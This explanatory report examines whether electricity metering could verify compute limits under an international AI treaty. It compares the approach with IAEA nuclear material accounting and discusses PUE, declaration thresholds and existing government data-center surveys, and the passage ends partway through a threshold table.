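# Electricity Use as a Measure of AI Compute in Treaty Verification

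## How a data center turns electricity into AI compute

A data center is a building or campus that houses computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Companies develop and run the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models in data centers full of specialized chips, and the biggest of these now need as much electricity as a city the size of San Diego. Governments that wanted to limit AI development by treaty would have to check how much computing power each party has and how it uses that power. Electricity use is one possible measure, because every calculation on a chip uses electricity and power companies already meter what they sell. In this way, electricity is a little like uranium, which nuclear inspectors keep accounts of.

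### What an agreement would limit

In this field, compute means the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Training is the stage in which a model learns from data, and recent training runs at the frontier took around 10²⁶ FLOP each, according to Ostrovsky (2026) in *What you need to know about AI energy use*. Running the finished model for its users, known as inference, takes additional compute.

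*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and notes that a limit can apply to total compute (FLOP) or to processing speed (FLOP per second). The first suits a cap on a training run, and the second a cap on the hardware a party may hold. The complete draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets both kinds of cap. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of Ostrovsky's figure for the frontier, and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. An H100-equivalent is AI hardware with the computing speed of one Nvidia H100 chip, and sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

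A verifier (the body or state that checks compliance) cannot count a run's operations after it ends. The resulting model is a file, which is easy to copy or hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about data and algorithms, which have a tiny physical footprint. Chips are harder to copy or hide because they are expensive and specialized, frontier work needs thousands of them, and they take up space, draw power and give off heat.

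Baker and colleagues would rather account for the use of chips than for electricity, because electricity has so many other uses. But power meters are among the sensors they would install in data centers to estimate how much the chips have computed. Electricity is therefore an indirect measure of compute, useful to the extent that someone can estimate operations from megawatts and can tell a data center from other large users of electricity, such as aluminum smelters.

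### From the grid to the chip

Most large sites take their electricity from the public grid over a high-voltage line. Some generate their own, at least at first. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a running record of one site by a research group that tracks AI hardware, describes how xAI powered its new data center in Memphis, Tennessee, with gas turbines just over the state border in Mississippi. Self-generation is electricity that is made at or for a site and does not pass through a utility's revenue meter.

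Transformers in a substation at the edge of the site lower the voltage to a level the buildings can use. Even a data center that starts on its own turbines almost always gets a substation, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, because nearly all data centers connect to the grid at some point. The utility bills the customer using a revenue meter, which is usually at or near the substation. The meter records all the electricity the customer takes from the grid as a single total, which includes the chips, chillers and office lights.

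The backup systems sit behind the meter. In an outage, batteries carry the load until the diesel generators start. Batteries can also absorb the swings in power demand that occur when thousands of AI chips pause at the same time. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, reports repeated swings of more than half of the servers' rated capacity within a second. If batteries absorb these swings, a meter on the grid side records a much smoother curve than the chips produce.

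Power distribution units then split the supply into circuits and feed the racks, which are cabinets about the size of a large refrigerator. The IEA expects a single advanced rack to have the peak demand of 65 households by 2027. Power supplies convert the grid's alternating current into the direct current that electronics need, though newer AI sites are moving toward distributing high-voltage direct current through the building instead. The power delivered to a rack runs ordinary processors, memory and network equipment as well as the AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW. That is about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server, which is slightly more than the average draw of an American household.

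Nearly all of this electricity ends up as heat. In a modern site, according to Ostrovsky, metal plates absorb the heat, a liquid coolant running through them carries it to a stream of water, and the water releases it outdoors. The outdoor equipment is large enough to see in satellite images, so Epoch AI estimates a site's power by counting the cooling units and fans and modeling how much heat each can remove. This method does not work everywhere. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, cools its buildings directly with air and, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, has no external cooling infrastructure.

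### Power, energy and utilisation, with one cluster as the example

The first group of chips at Colossus 2, which started up in October 2025, is a convenient example because the company disclosed its size. It has about 110,000 Nvidia processors, in servers that draw about 210 megawatts.

Power is the rate of electricity use, measured in megawatts (MW). Energy is power added up over time, measured in megawatt-hours (MWh). Servers that draw 210 MW continuously use 210 MWh in an hour and 5,040 MWh in a day. In the treaty limits, a cap on hardware applies to a rate and a cap on a training run applies to a total. Calculating the average rate from a total also requires the duration. Training Grok 4, an xAI model from 2025, took 0.31 terawatt-hours (310,000 MWh), according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026).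 That would average 129 MW over 100 days, or half as much over 200 days.

IT load is the power that reaches the computing equipment, excluding cooling and electrical losses. It is somewhat larger than the power the AI servers draw, because a site also runs other computing equipment. Epoch AI adds 14% for this other equipment, which raises the 210 MW in the example to 239 MW.

Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the energy entering a data center divided by the energy reaching its computing equipment. If 130,000 MWh enter a site and 100,000 MWh reach the computers, the PUE is 1.3. *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) points to an international standard for PUE in the ISO/IEC 30134 series. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centers in 2025, while the Uptime Institute, an industry body, reports an average of 1.44 for sites of 30 MW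 and up. Epoch AI mostly uses a "peak PUE", the ratio of a site's total power capacity to its IT capacity, which is slightly higher because cooling must handle hot summer days. At Epoch's default of 1.4 for operators outside the giant cloud companies, the 239 MW of IT load would need about 335 MW at the site boundary. PUE measures how efficiently a site delivers power to its computers and cools them. It doesn't measure what the computers do, and the power drawn by idle servers counts toward the IT load too.

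The same assumptions give a rough estimate of how much electricity reaches the AI chips. For one recent Nvidia rack design, Epoch AI estimates 1.74 watts of IT load for every watt used by the AI chips. If a site with a PUE of 1.2 draws 100 MW, 83 MW reach the computing equipment and 48 MW reach the AI chips, which agrees with Ostrovsky's statement that the chips get less than half. The AI servers, including their chips, get 73 MW, close to the 75% that Tanner and colleagues report for large data centers built for AI. Of the power that doesn't reach the AI chips, more goes to other electronics than to cooling.

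Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that a workload achieves. Epoch AI rates the example cluster at 278,000 H100-equivalents. An H100 peaks at about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers, the format that Epoch AI believes most frontier training uses, so the cluster peaks at 5.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Scher and colleagues assume a utilisation of 50% when they estimate the cost of training runs. At 50%, the cluster would reach the draft treaty's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in about an hour. The 16 H100-equivalents that the draft leaves unmonitored would take a week to reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the ban threshold.

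### How much power AI uses now

By the end of November 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, which now belongs to SpaceXAI, as the largest AI data center in operation, with 1,246 MW of IT power. Such rankings go out of date quickly. On November 6, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still ranked New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 second, at 946 MW. The power figures are also outside estimates. Epoch AI expects its figures for IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For Colossus 2, that gives a range of 890 to 1,740 MW, so the order of the top two could easily be wrong.

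| Site | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

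The last column, calculated from Epoch AI's figures, shows one reason compute can't be inferred from power alone. New Carlisle has a quarter more power than Abilene but a fifth less compute, because Amazon uses its own Trainium2 chips there, which do less computation per watt than Abilene's.

The ratio also changes over time. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that since 2024 the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, while the record for compute has doubled every seven months. The leading data centers of mid-2024 had only 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

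All these megawatt figures are capacities. Average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. This percentage is separate from utilisation, which concerns a chip's speed while it is working. At 60% to 80% of capacity, the computers at Colossus 2, at its present size, would use 6.5 to 8.7 terawatt-hours (TWh, a million MWh) a year.

The IEA estimates that the world's data centers used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. That is an average of 55 gigawatts and about 1.5% of the world's electricity. The share is much higher in some places, at about 5% in the United States, more than 20% in Ireland and more than a quarter in Virginia. AI-focused sites used 155 TWh of the 2025 total, 50% more than the year before. The IEA projects that all data centers together will use 950 TWh in 2030.

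Other estimates differ widely. *Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%* (Storrow, 2026) summarizes a study by the International Data Center Authority, a think tank, which puts data centers at nearly 2% of world electricity consumption, with 256 TWh in the United States and 74.4 TWh in China. S&P Global estimates that data centers worldwide used 788 TWh in 2025. That is about 300 TWh more than the IEA's estimate, a gap almost twice as large as the electricity use of all AI-focused data centers that year. Our World in Data attributes perhaps two-thirds of the gap to cryptocurrency mining, which S&P includes, and the rest to differences in method. The world total is too uncertain for anyone to find a hidden AI program by subtracting the electricity use of known sites from it.

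### Checking declared sites and finding undeclared ones

Baker and colleagues divide verification into confirming that declared uses of compute follow the rules and confirming that there are no undeclared uses. They include secret work in a known data center in the second category. For verifiers who use electricity data, it is more practical to separate known sites from unknown ones, because the methods depend on whether the verifier knows where the site is.

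A declared site is a data center that a party, called the declarant, has reported to the verifier. The verifier can ask what hardware is in the building, install meters or read existing ones, and do compute accounting, which means comparing the site's total compute with the compute needed for its declared workloads. The declarant could cheat by falsifying a reading or by declaring harmless work to cover for something else.

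A verifier cannot meter undeclared data centers, so it has to search a whole region's electricity records, or other signs of a large load, for consumption that no known customer explains. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include some monitoring of power consumption for this purpose. The search would be broad even for large sites in peacetime, when few owners are trying to hide. Epoch AI estimates that its database, built from satellite images, permits and company statements, covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%.

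A party that intends to cheat will exploit the weaker of the two checks, so excellent meters at declared sites do little good if an undeclared site can go unnoticed. It could also split the violation between a declared data center and a hidden one, keeping each part too small to count as a breach. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer against this, such as setting the threshold for each check at half of the overall limit.

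## How far electricity can be accounted for like nuclear material

The split between checking declared sites and searching for undeclared ones comes from nuclear inspection. Baker and colleagues started from the framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a separate body from the IEA. IAEA inspectors ask whether a state's declaration is correct and whether it is complete. To check correctness, the IAEA relies mainly on bookkeeping. Since 1962 its inspectors have visited nuclear plants to compare the operators' accounts with the material there. Electricity use is also metered and recorded in accounts, so some of this method might carry over.

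### How the IAEA accounts for uranium and plutonium

The basic unit is the material balance area, which may be a whole plant or part of one. The IAEA (2022), in its *Safeguards Glossary*, sets two conditions for drawing the boundary. It must be possible to determine the quantity in every transfer across it, and to measure the stock inside when necessary. The operator periodically measures the stock, and the inspectors verify the result. Any difference between the amount in the books and the amount on hand is called material unaccounted for, or MUF. The equation, as in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for*, is:

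MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X the sum of increases, Y the sum of decreases, and PE the physical inventory at the end. Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, takes in 800 kg and ships 700 kg. Its records then show 300 kg. If the operator finds only 296 kg, the MUF is 4 kg.

Material at a power reactor comes in fuel assemblies that can be counted, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other result requires an investigation. A reprocessing plant handles material in bulk because it dissolves spent fuel to extract the plutonium. No one can measure the contents of all its tanks and pipes exactly, so the IAEA expects some MUF and tests whether measurement error could explain it.

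The IAEA also has to decide how much missing material matters and how quickly inspectors must notice the loss. A significant quantity is the approximate amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacturing. The time limit depends on the conversion time, which is how long it would take to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon. The 2022 glossary gives the same significant quantities and conversion times as the 2001 edition, where the IAEA also set numerical goals for timely detection.

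| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), unirradiated | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
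| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The 2001 edition allows longer detection times in states where the IAEA has concluded that there are no undeclared materials or activities. The agency now also sets performance targets for individual states, based on the ways each could acquire material for a weapon.

Accounting works least well at large bulk-handling plants, because measurement error grows with the amount of material while the significant quantity of plutonium stays at 8 kg. For plutonium reprocessing, the IAEA expects a standard deviation of 1% in the material balance. This is 8 kg, a full significant quantity, for a plant that processes 800 kg between inventories, and 80 kg for one that processes 8,000 kg. To have a 90% chance of detection with a false alarm rate of 5%, both typical IAEA settings,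 a loss has to be about 2.9 standard deviations. Accounting alone could then detect the loss of 8 kg only at plants that process less than about 270 kg between inventories.

An operator could remove a little nuclear material at a time and let measurement error hide the loss. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras, and at some large plants they calculate material balances in near real time.

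### What the Additional Protocol added

A state's accounts can balance and still omit a secret plant. According to the IAEA, experience in Iraq and North Korea showed that verification must also cover possible undeclared material and activities. In May 1997 the agency's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which states can add to their existing safeguards agreements.

The protocol extends the declaration well beyond nuclear material. Under the text in the *NPT Briefing Book* of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), a state must describe every building on each nuclear site and what it is for. It must also declare:

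- nuclear fuel research that involves no nuclear material
- the scale of certain manufacturing activities
- the capacity of its uranium mines
- exports of specified equipment, every quarter
- its plans for the nuclear fuel cycle over the next ten years

Most of the declaration is due within 180 days, with updates every May.

Much of this information is descriptive. For mines and raw uranium, the text specifies that the declaration "does not require detailed nuclear material accountancy". Inspectors are not allowed to check the declarations "mechanistically or systematically". They can visit nuclear sites selectively to look for undeclared activity, and can ask to visit other declared locations to resolve a question or an inconsistency. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours for another building on a site they are already inspecting. The state usually gets a chance to explain an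 inconsistency before inspectors ask for access. Inspectors can also ask to take environmental samples at any location they name.

An IAEA status report (2025) lists 144 states with additional protocols in force on June 30, 2025. For 2024, the IAEA examined 137 states that had both a protocol and a comprehensive safeguards agreement. It concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them, but for 61 others it could reach a conclusion only about declared material. Even with the wider powers a protocol gives inspectors, it is much harder to establish that a state's declarations are complete than that they are correct.

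Comprehensive safeguards apply to states without nuclear weapons. The five recognized nuclear-weapon states, which include the United States and China, accept safeguards voluntarily and choose which protocol measures to adopt. The nuclear system therefore offers little experience of full accounting for nuclear material in the two countries that matter most for an AI agreement.

### Where electricity resembles nuclear material

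Energy is conserved, so a verifier can draw up an energy balance for any boundary, such as a campus, a building or a row of racks. The energy that enters must equal the sum of what leaves, what is used inside and what goes into storage. Suppose the meter at a substation records 240,000 MWh in a month, while the meters inside the site, plus an allowance for transformer losses, add up to 230,000 MWh. Unless a meter or the allowance is wrong, an undeclared load between the substation meter and the site meters is drawing an average of 14 MW.

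An electricity balance is simpler than a nuclear one because batteries hold little energy compared with what a site uses in a month. The beginning and ending inventories (PB and PE) are therefore almost negligible, which leaves a comparison of the electricity that came in with what the equipment used. Meters also run continuously, so a verifier could check the balance every hour without interrupting the site's work.

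Electricity accounting, however, has the same problem at large sites. The example cluster at Colossus 2 would need about 241,000 MWh in a 30-day month. A 1% discrepancy would be about 2,400 MWh, enough to run 2,800 H100-equivalents of the same hardware. At 50% utilisation, that hardware would reach the draft treaty's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP about every four days. Accurate meters help, but the error in any allowance for losses still grows with the size of the site.

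Nuclear accounts also benefit from having two parties to every shipment. If one plant ships a drum as 100 kg of uranium oxide and the next plant measures 95 kg, the accounts show a shipper/receiver difference of 5 kg. A sale of electricity also has two parties, and their financial interests are opposed. The utility loses money if the meter reads too low, and the customer overpays if it reads too high. A company that wanted to hide some of its consumption would have to deceive the utility or enlist its help.

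This protection is much weaker against a state, which may own both the utility and the data center, or can order both to report the same false figure. In nuclear trade, the IAEA matches one state's reported shipments with another's receipts, so a false entry would require two governments to cooperate. Most electricity never crosses a border, and self-generated electricity may have no seller.

### Electricity leaves nothing to recount

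When nuclear records are bad or missing, inspectors can measure the material itself. Baker and colleagues point out that the IAEA commonly responds to ambiguous findings by re-establishing a plant's physical inventory, although this is slow and expensive. Iran is an example of why this matters. By November 2025, five months after military attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged ones, but the IAEA's director general was still urging Iran to give them access to its stocks of enriched uranium (IAEA, 2025). The gap was serious because Iran could have moved material in the meantime. But uranium lasts, so inspectors who reach it can still weigh it and measure its enrichment.

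Electricity turns into heat almost as soon as a chip uses it, and afterwards only the record remains. If a day is missing from the record, no one can measure that day's use later. The verifier can set an upper limit by assuming the site ran at full power throughout, but the limit may be too high to be useful. For the Colossus 2 cluster at 50% utilisation, one missing day could conceal 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 24 times the draft treaty's ban threshold. Data from the grid operator might narrow the range, though these are also only records. Inspectors can recount the chips, but the count shows only how much computing was possible during the gap.

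Detection also has to be faster than for nuclear material. Someone who steals plutonium still has to make it into a weapon, and the IAEA bases its timeliness goals on how long that takes. With AI training, the calculation itself is the forbidden act, and the model exists once it ends. The larger the cluster, the less time there is to detect the run. At 50% utilisation, 1,000 H100-equivalents would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days, and 10,000 would take a little over one day. Monthly electricity bills would match the IAEA's strictest timeliness goal, but either run could start and finish between two bills.

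### Why no fixed number of megawatt-hours can be a significant quantity

Inspectors account for plutonium in kilograms because building a weapon takes a certain mass of it. An AI treaty limits computing operations, but an energy balance accounts for megawatt-hours, so the verifier needs a way to convert megawatt-hours into operations.

The IAEA makes a similar conversion for reactors. Plutonium forms in the fuel as a reactor runs, and the IAEA accepts the relationship between power generated and plutonium produced as a basis for accounting for the plutonium. But the physics of the reactor and its fuel determine that relationship, and inspectors can check the plutonium afterwards. Compute would need a similarly firm relationship to electricity use, such as a minimum energy per operation for all chips.

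Physics does provide a minimum, but it is far too low to help. Landauer's principle concerns irreversible operations, in which a computer discards information. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms (2016)* gives the example of an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. When the output is 0, there is no way to tell from it which inputs were 0. Discarding one bit of information releases at least this much energy as heat:

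E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is the Boltzmann constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, E is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Real chips use far more energy than the Landauer minimum. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors (2023)* puts a 16-bit floating-point operation at about 150 femtojoules (1.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules), which is the Landauer minimum for discarding about 50 million bits. The number of bits an operation actually discards depends on the circuit. If it is 1,000, the theoretical minimum for 10²⁴ FLOP is 2.9 million joules, or 0.8 kilowatt-hours, which an average American household uses in about 40 minutes. The Colossus 2 cluster would need about 335 megawatt-hours for the same number of operations, roughly 400,000 times as much.

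A significant quantity based on the physical minimum would therefore be less than one kilowatt-hour, which no one could enforce. Reversible computing, in which the inputs can always be recovered from the outputs, could in principle go below even this minimum. Current transistors have practical limits well above Landauer's, but a treaty might have to outlast that technology.

The energy per operation also depends on the program. According to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, reading one bit from a memory chip takes about 5 picojoules, as much energy as 33 operations on 16-bit numbers. Fetching a 16-bit number takes as much energy as about 530 operations. A program that reuses each number many times before fetching another can do far more arithmetic per megawatt-hour than one that constantly goes back to memory.

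Chips also differ in how much computing they do per megawatt, as at New Carlisle and Abilene. The IAEA sets different significant quantities for different materials, and a treaty could similarly set a number of megawatt-hours for each type of chip. But while inspectors can determine uranium's enrichment from a sample, they can't tell from a reading of total energy which chips used it.

A treaty could still use a megawatt-hour threshold to trigger questions, basing it on the most efficient chips available and revising it regularly. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to reduce the compute needed for dangerous capabilities, so the FLOP limit behind the threshold would also have to fall over time. By contrast, the significant quantity of plutonium was 8 kg in both 2001 and 2022.

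### Electricity compared with other resources for AI

Electricity might still be the best resource to account for if the alternatives were worse. Baker and colleagues compare six resources by how specialized they are for large-scale AI and how large a physical footprint they have. Specialization and a large footprint both make verification less intrusive. With a more specialized resource, inspectors see less of a party's unrelated activities.

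| Resource | Specialized to large-scale AI? | Physical footprint |
|---|---|---|
| High-end AI chips | Relatively specialized | Relatively large |
| Electricity | Somewhat, in some cases | Relatively large |
| Training data | Somewhat | Small |
| Algorithms | Relatively specialized | Small |
| Researchers and engineers | Somewhat | Medium |
| Cooling water | No | Varies |

Only chips rate well on both. Electricity's qualified rating reflects the unusually high power density of AI data centers, the largest of which often have their own substations or a power plant next door. An owner could make this less conspicuous by spreading the chips over many sites. Power plants have a large footprint, but moving electricity takes less infrastructure than generating it, so tracing a plant's output to all its users may be hard.

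These ratings are broad judgments, but consumption figures support the rating for electricity, since AI-focused data centers use only about 0.5% of the world's supply. Comprehensive safeguards can cover all the nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities because the nuclear industry is small and specialized. A comparable system for electricity would have to account for about 200 times as much as these data centers use, including the supply to homes, hospitals and military bases.

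The Additional Protocol is a more realistic model, because it uses information that doesn't have to balance. Suppose a party declares a building whose equipment should draw 50 MW, and the utility's records show 80 MW. The verifier can ask what is using the extra 30 MW, though the discrepancy doesn't prove a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest first requesting clarification, then opening a focused investigation if the answer is inadequate. In extreme cases, the verifier could demand that the party switch off some or all of its clusters until the investigation ends.

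## Deciding what data centers must declare about their power

A verifier can compare 50 MW of declared equipment with 80 MW in a utility's records only if the treaty requires a declaration. The declaration doesn't prove anything by itself, but it commits the declarant to figures that verifiers can later check against meter readings, utility records and inspections. The drafters therefore have to choose figures that verifiers can check in these ways.

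### Which sites have to declare

An AI treaty limits compute, so the drafters can calculate power from the number of chips. A cluster's power draw at the site boundary is the number of chips times the power per chip (including its share of the server) times the PUE. For the 16 H100-equivalents that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, this is 16 × 1.3 kW × 1.2, or 25 kW, about as much as 20 American homes use. Koopmanschap and Barten list two other proposals that would regulate clusters by speed, one starting at 10¹⁷ FLOP per second and the other at 10¹⁸. With 8-bit numbers, those limits equal 50 and 500 H100s, which draw 78 kW and 780 kW. An H100 processes 16-bit numbers half as fast, so with those the chip counts and power double.

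A government can't ask every 25 kW customer to prove that it isn't running a data center, so a treaty could use two rules to decide who must declare. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to declare them, however little power they draw. Every data center above perhaps 1 MW would also have to declare, whatever hardware it contained. The first rule matches the treaty's limit but relies on owners to report their chips honestly. The second stops an owner from avoiding declaration by claiming that a large building contains only ordinary servers.

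Any power threshold would have to fall along with the FLOP limit as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of a threefold improvement each year, which would lower a 1 MW threshold to about 110 kW after two years. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, deliberately assume that developers will be able to train large models across many data centers with little loss of efficiency. If they are right, a treaty also can't ignore small sites that look harmless individually.

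### Building, campus or company

If the 1 MW threshold applied to each building, an operator could house almost 14,000 H100s on a campus of 20 buildings, each with 0.9 MW of IT load, and declare nothing. At 50% utilisation, the chips would reach the draft treaty's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 20 hours. Applying the threshold to the whole campus closes this loophole. It also suits the energy balance, because buildings on a campus often share a substation.

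It is better to declare power for each campus than for a whole company, because a company-wide total would be hard to check when no single meter records it. But a company could train one model across several campuses. Each declaration should therefore name the owner of the building, the owner of the chips and the developer training the model, which may be three different companies, so that the verifier can add up each company's sites.

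Two provisions of the draft treaty would make campus declarations easier to interpret. Parties would try not to house AI chips alongside unrelated computers, and they could not spread the chips over so many places that monitoring became infeasible. The first provision would be a significant change for cloud companies that now run both in the same buildings.

### Which figures, and how often

Connected capacity is the most power the grid connection can deliver. It rarely changes and the utility has it on file, so a false figure is easy to catch, at least when the utility is independent. It is a poor measure of actual use, though, because companies often reserve capacity years before they need it.

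Peak demand, in megawatts, gives a minimum for the equipment on site. A campus that has drawn 100 MW must have equipment that can use at least 100 MW. A low peak doesn't prove that a campus has little equipment, since some of the hardware may have been off.

A site's total energy use over a period, in megawatt-hours, puts an upper limit on how much computing it could have done, but doesn't show when the computing happened. A site that draws 70 MW throughout a 30-day month uses 50,400 MWh, the same as one that draws 100 MW for 21 days and then shuts down for nine. Hourly readings would distinguish the two, but they are more sensitive because a competitor could learn from them when a company starts and stops its large training runs.

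The declarant also has to report any electricity it generates itself and any change in the energy stored in its batteries. The utility's meter doesn't record self-generated electricity, and it records battery energy when the batteries charge, which may be in an earlier reporting period than when the energy is used. Power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total energy use divided by the energy used by its computers, can then be used to calculate the share that reached the computers. It would be safer to require the two energy figures themselves, since rounding a PUE can hide thousands of chips at a large site.

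Only a chip inventory shows how much computing each megawatt-hour could have done. In the draft treaty, the chip register lists the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Broken chips count as working until someone certifies their destruction. This makes sense for preventing theft but would distort a power check. If 3,200 chips at a site are broken and the verifier assumes they are running, the expected load is about 4 MW too high, enough to hide 3,200 undeclared chips. The declaration should list broken chips separately.

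Chips and grid connections change slowly enough for quarterly reports. Scher and colleagues would require the first register within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, an update at least every 90 days, and 14 days' notice before anyone moves chips. Energy figures are worth collecting monthly, with hourly readings attached. Monthly figures would arrive too late to stop a fast training run, so declarations are for checking what happened and planning inspections. To detect a run while it is under way, the verifier would need a meter it can read directly.

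### What the treaty proposals ask for

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals in July 2026 and counted five as including power monitoring: the draft treaty, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, *Verification for International AI Governance*, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and a study by Wasil and colleagues. They counted only monitoring meant to find hidden data centers, so the five do not include Baker and colleagues, who propose power meters for declared ones.

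Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe two ways to monitor energy use without a declaration. In the passive method, a state obtains another's grid data by espionage. The active method uses devices to measure activity on the grid. They argue that a verifier who knows how much energy reaches a data center can estimate the FLOP completed there, though they expect such coarse measurements to reveal only large violations. As a precedent, they cite economics researchers who compared China's reported growth with its energy use and suspected that the growth was exaggerated.

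Scher and colleagues would have parties declare chips rather than megawatts, with power as supporting evidence. They rate power data as very useful to foreign verifiers for clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, but only somewhat useful to a government searching its own territory, presumably because the government has better sources. They don't rely on it for clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents or fewer. They consider electricity data less sensitive than other intelligence and therefore easier to share, which is a good reason to add it to the register.

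Harack and colleagues treat investment in power infrastructure as something states can observe without each other's cooperation. They also discuss a chip registry and the possibility that armed forces may refuse to disclose where their chips are, which would affect any power declaration. A state could take public responsibility for certain chips without giving their location. An energy balance could not cover those chips, because it needs a boundary around a known place.

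### What governments already collect

Several governments already gather some of these figures, mainly to plan their grids or save energy. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Department of Energy's statistical agency, is working toward a national survey. In March 2026, EIA (2026) announced voluntary pilot studies in Texas, Washington state, and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It planned to ask 196 companies about at least one data center each in the pilot regions. That is enough to test a questionnaire, but a treaty would need data on every site, including any that companies would prefer not to disclose.

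The pilot questions cover close to what a treaty declaration would. In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA (2026) listed questions on on-site generation, annual electricity consumption, PUE, servers, cooling and floor area, though each respondent would get only some of them. The agency planned a second round in at least three more states and then a mandatory survey.

On November 27, 2026, EIA proposed the national survey as Form EIA-872. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), it would apply to data centers with an IT design capacity of at least 1 MW and collect figures for the previous year. EIA expects about 1,400 respondents and a total of 12,200 hours, which is under nine hours and about $830 per response. That cost would be trivial for a treaty. The public can comment until January 26, 2027, and EIA intends to start the survey that year.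 Its notice did not list the questions or settle whether companies would have to answer. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), adds that a campus whose buildings share power and cooling would count as one facility, which would make it harder to avoid the survey by splitting a data center into many small buildings.

Other US measures would collect data from utilities. On November 19, the Senate voted 62–33 for the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The act would require utilities to report their sales to data centers separately, according to a fact sheet cited in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026). 商傳媒 reports that EIA would collect these figures by amending Form 861, its existing annual survey of utilities. On December 2, Patel (2026) reported in *Congress Approves Bipartisan Energy Permitting Bill, Sends Measure to Trump* that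 Congress had passed the bill and sent it to the president. It was not yet law at that point.

According to 商傳媒, federal regulators have also approved a proposal for utilities to report customers of 50 MW or more to a large-load registry, a threshold that applies in PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern United States. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that the Department of Energy, in an October filing about PJM, argued for continuously tracking whether projects enter service or are delayed, reduced or cancelled, to help assign the cost of new power plants to the right customers. A verifier could use the same information to learn of a large site well before its chips arrive.

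The European Union's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive already requires data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power demand to file yearly reports that include their total energy use and the energy used by their computers. Many operators did not report in the first round. The directive also exempts sites that serve only defense or civil protection, which would be a serious gap in an agreement meant to constrain states.

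Ireland's Central Statistics Office uses the network operator's meter records, so its totals don't depend on companies answering a survey. In China, the Energy Conservation Law requires organizations that use at least 10,000 tonnes of coal equivalent a year to report their energy use to the government. That equals about 81,000 MWh of electricity a year, or an average load of 9.3 MW. The law applies to large energy users in general, so a verifier would still have to identify the data centers among them.

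The table shows how much AI hardware could stay just below each threshold, assuming H100s at 1.3 kW each, a PUE of 1.2 and a utilisation of 50%.

| Scheme | Threshold | H100s just below it | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty's chip register | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | 2 years |
| EU reporting | 0.5 MW of IT power | 380 | 30 days |
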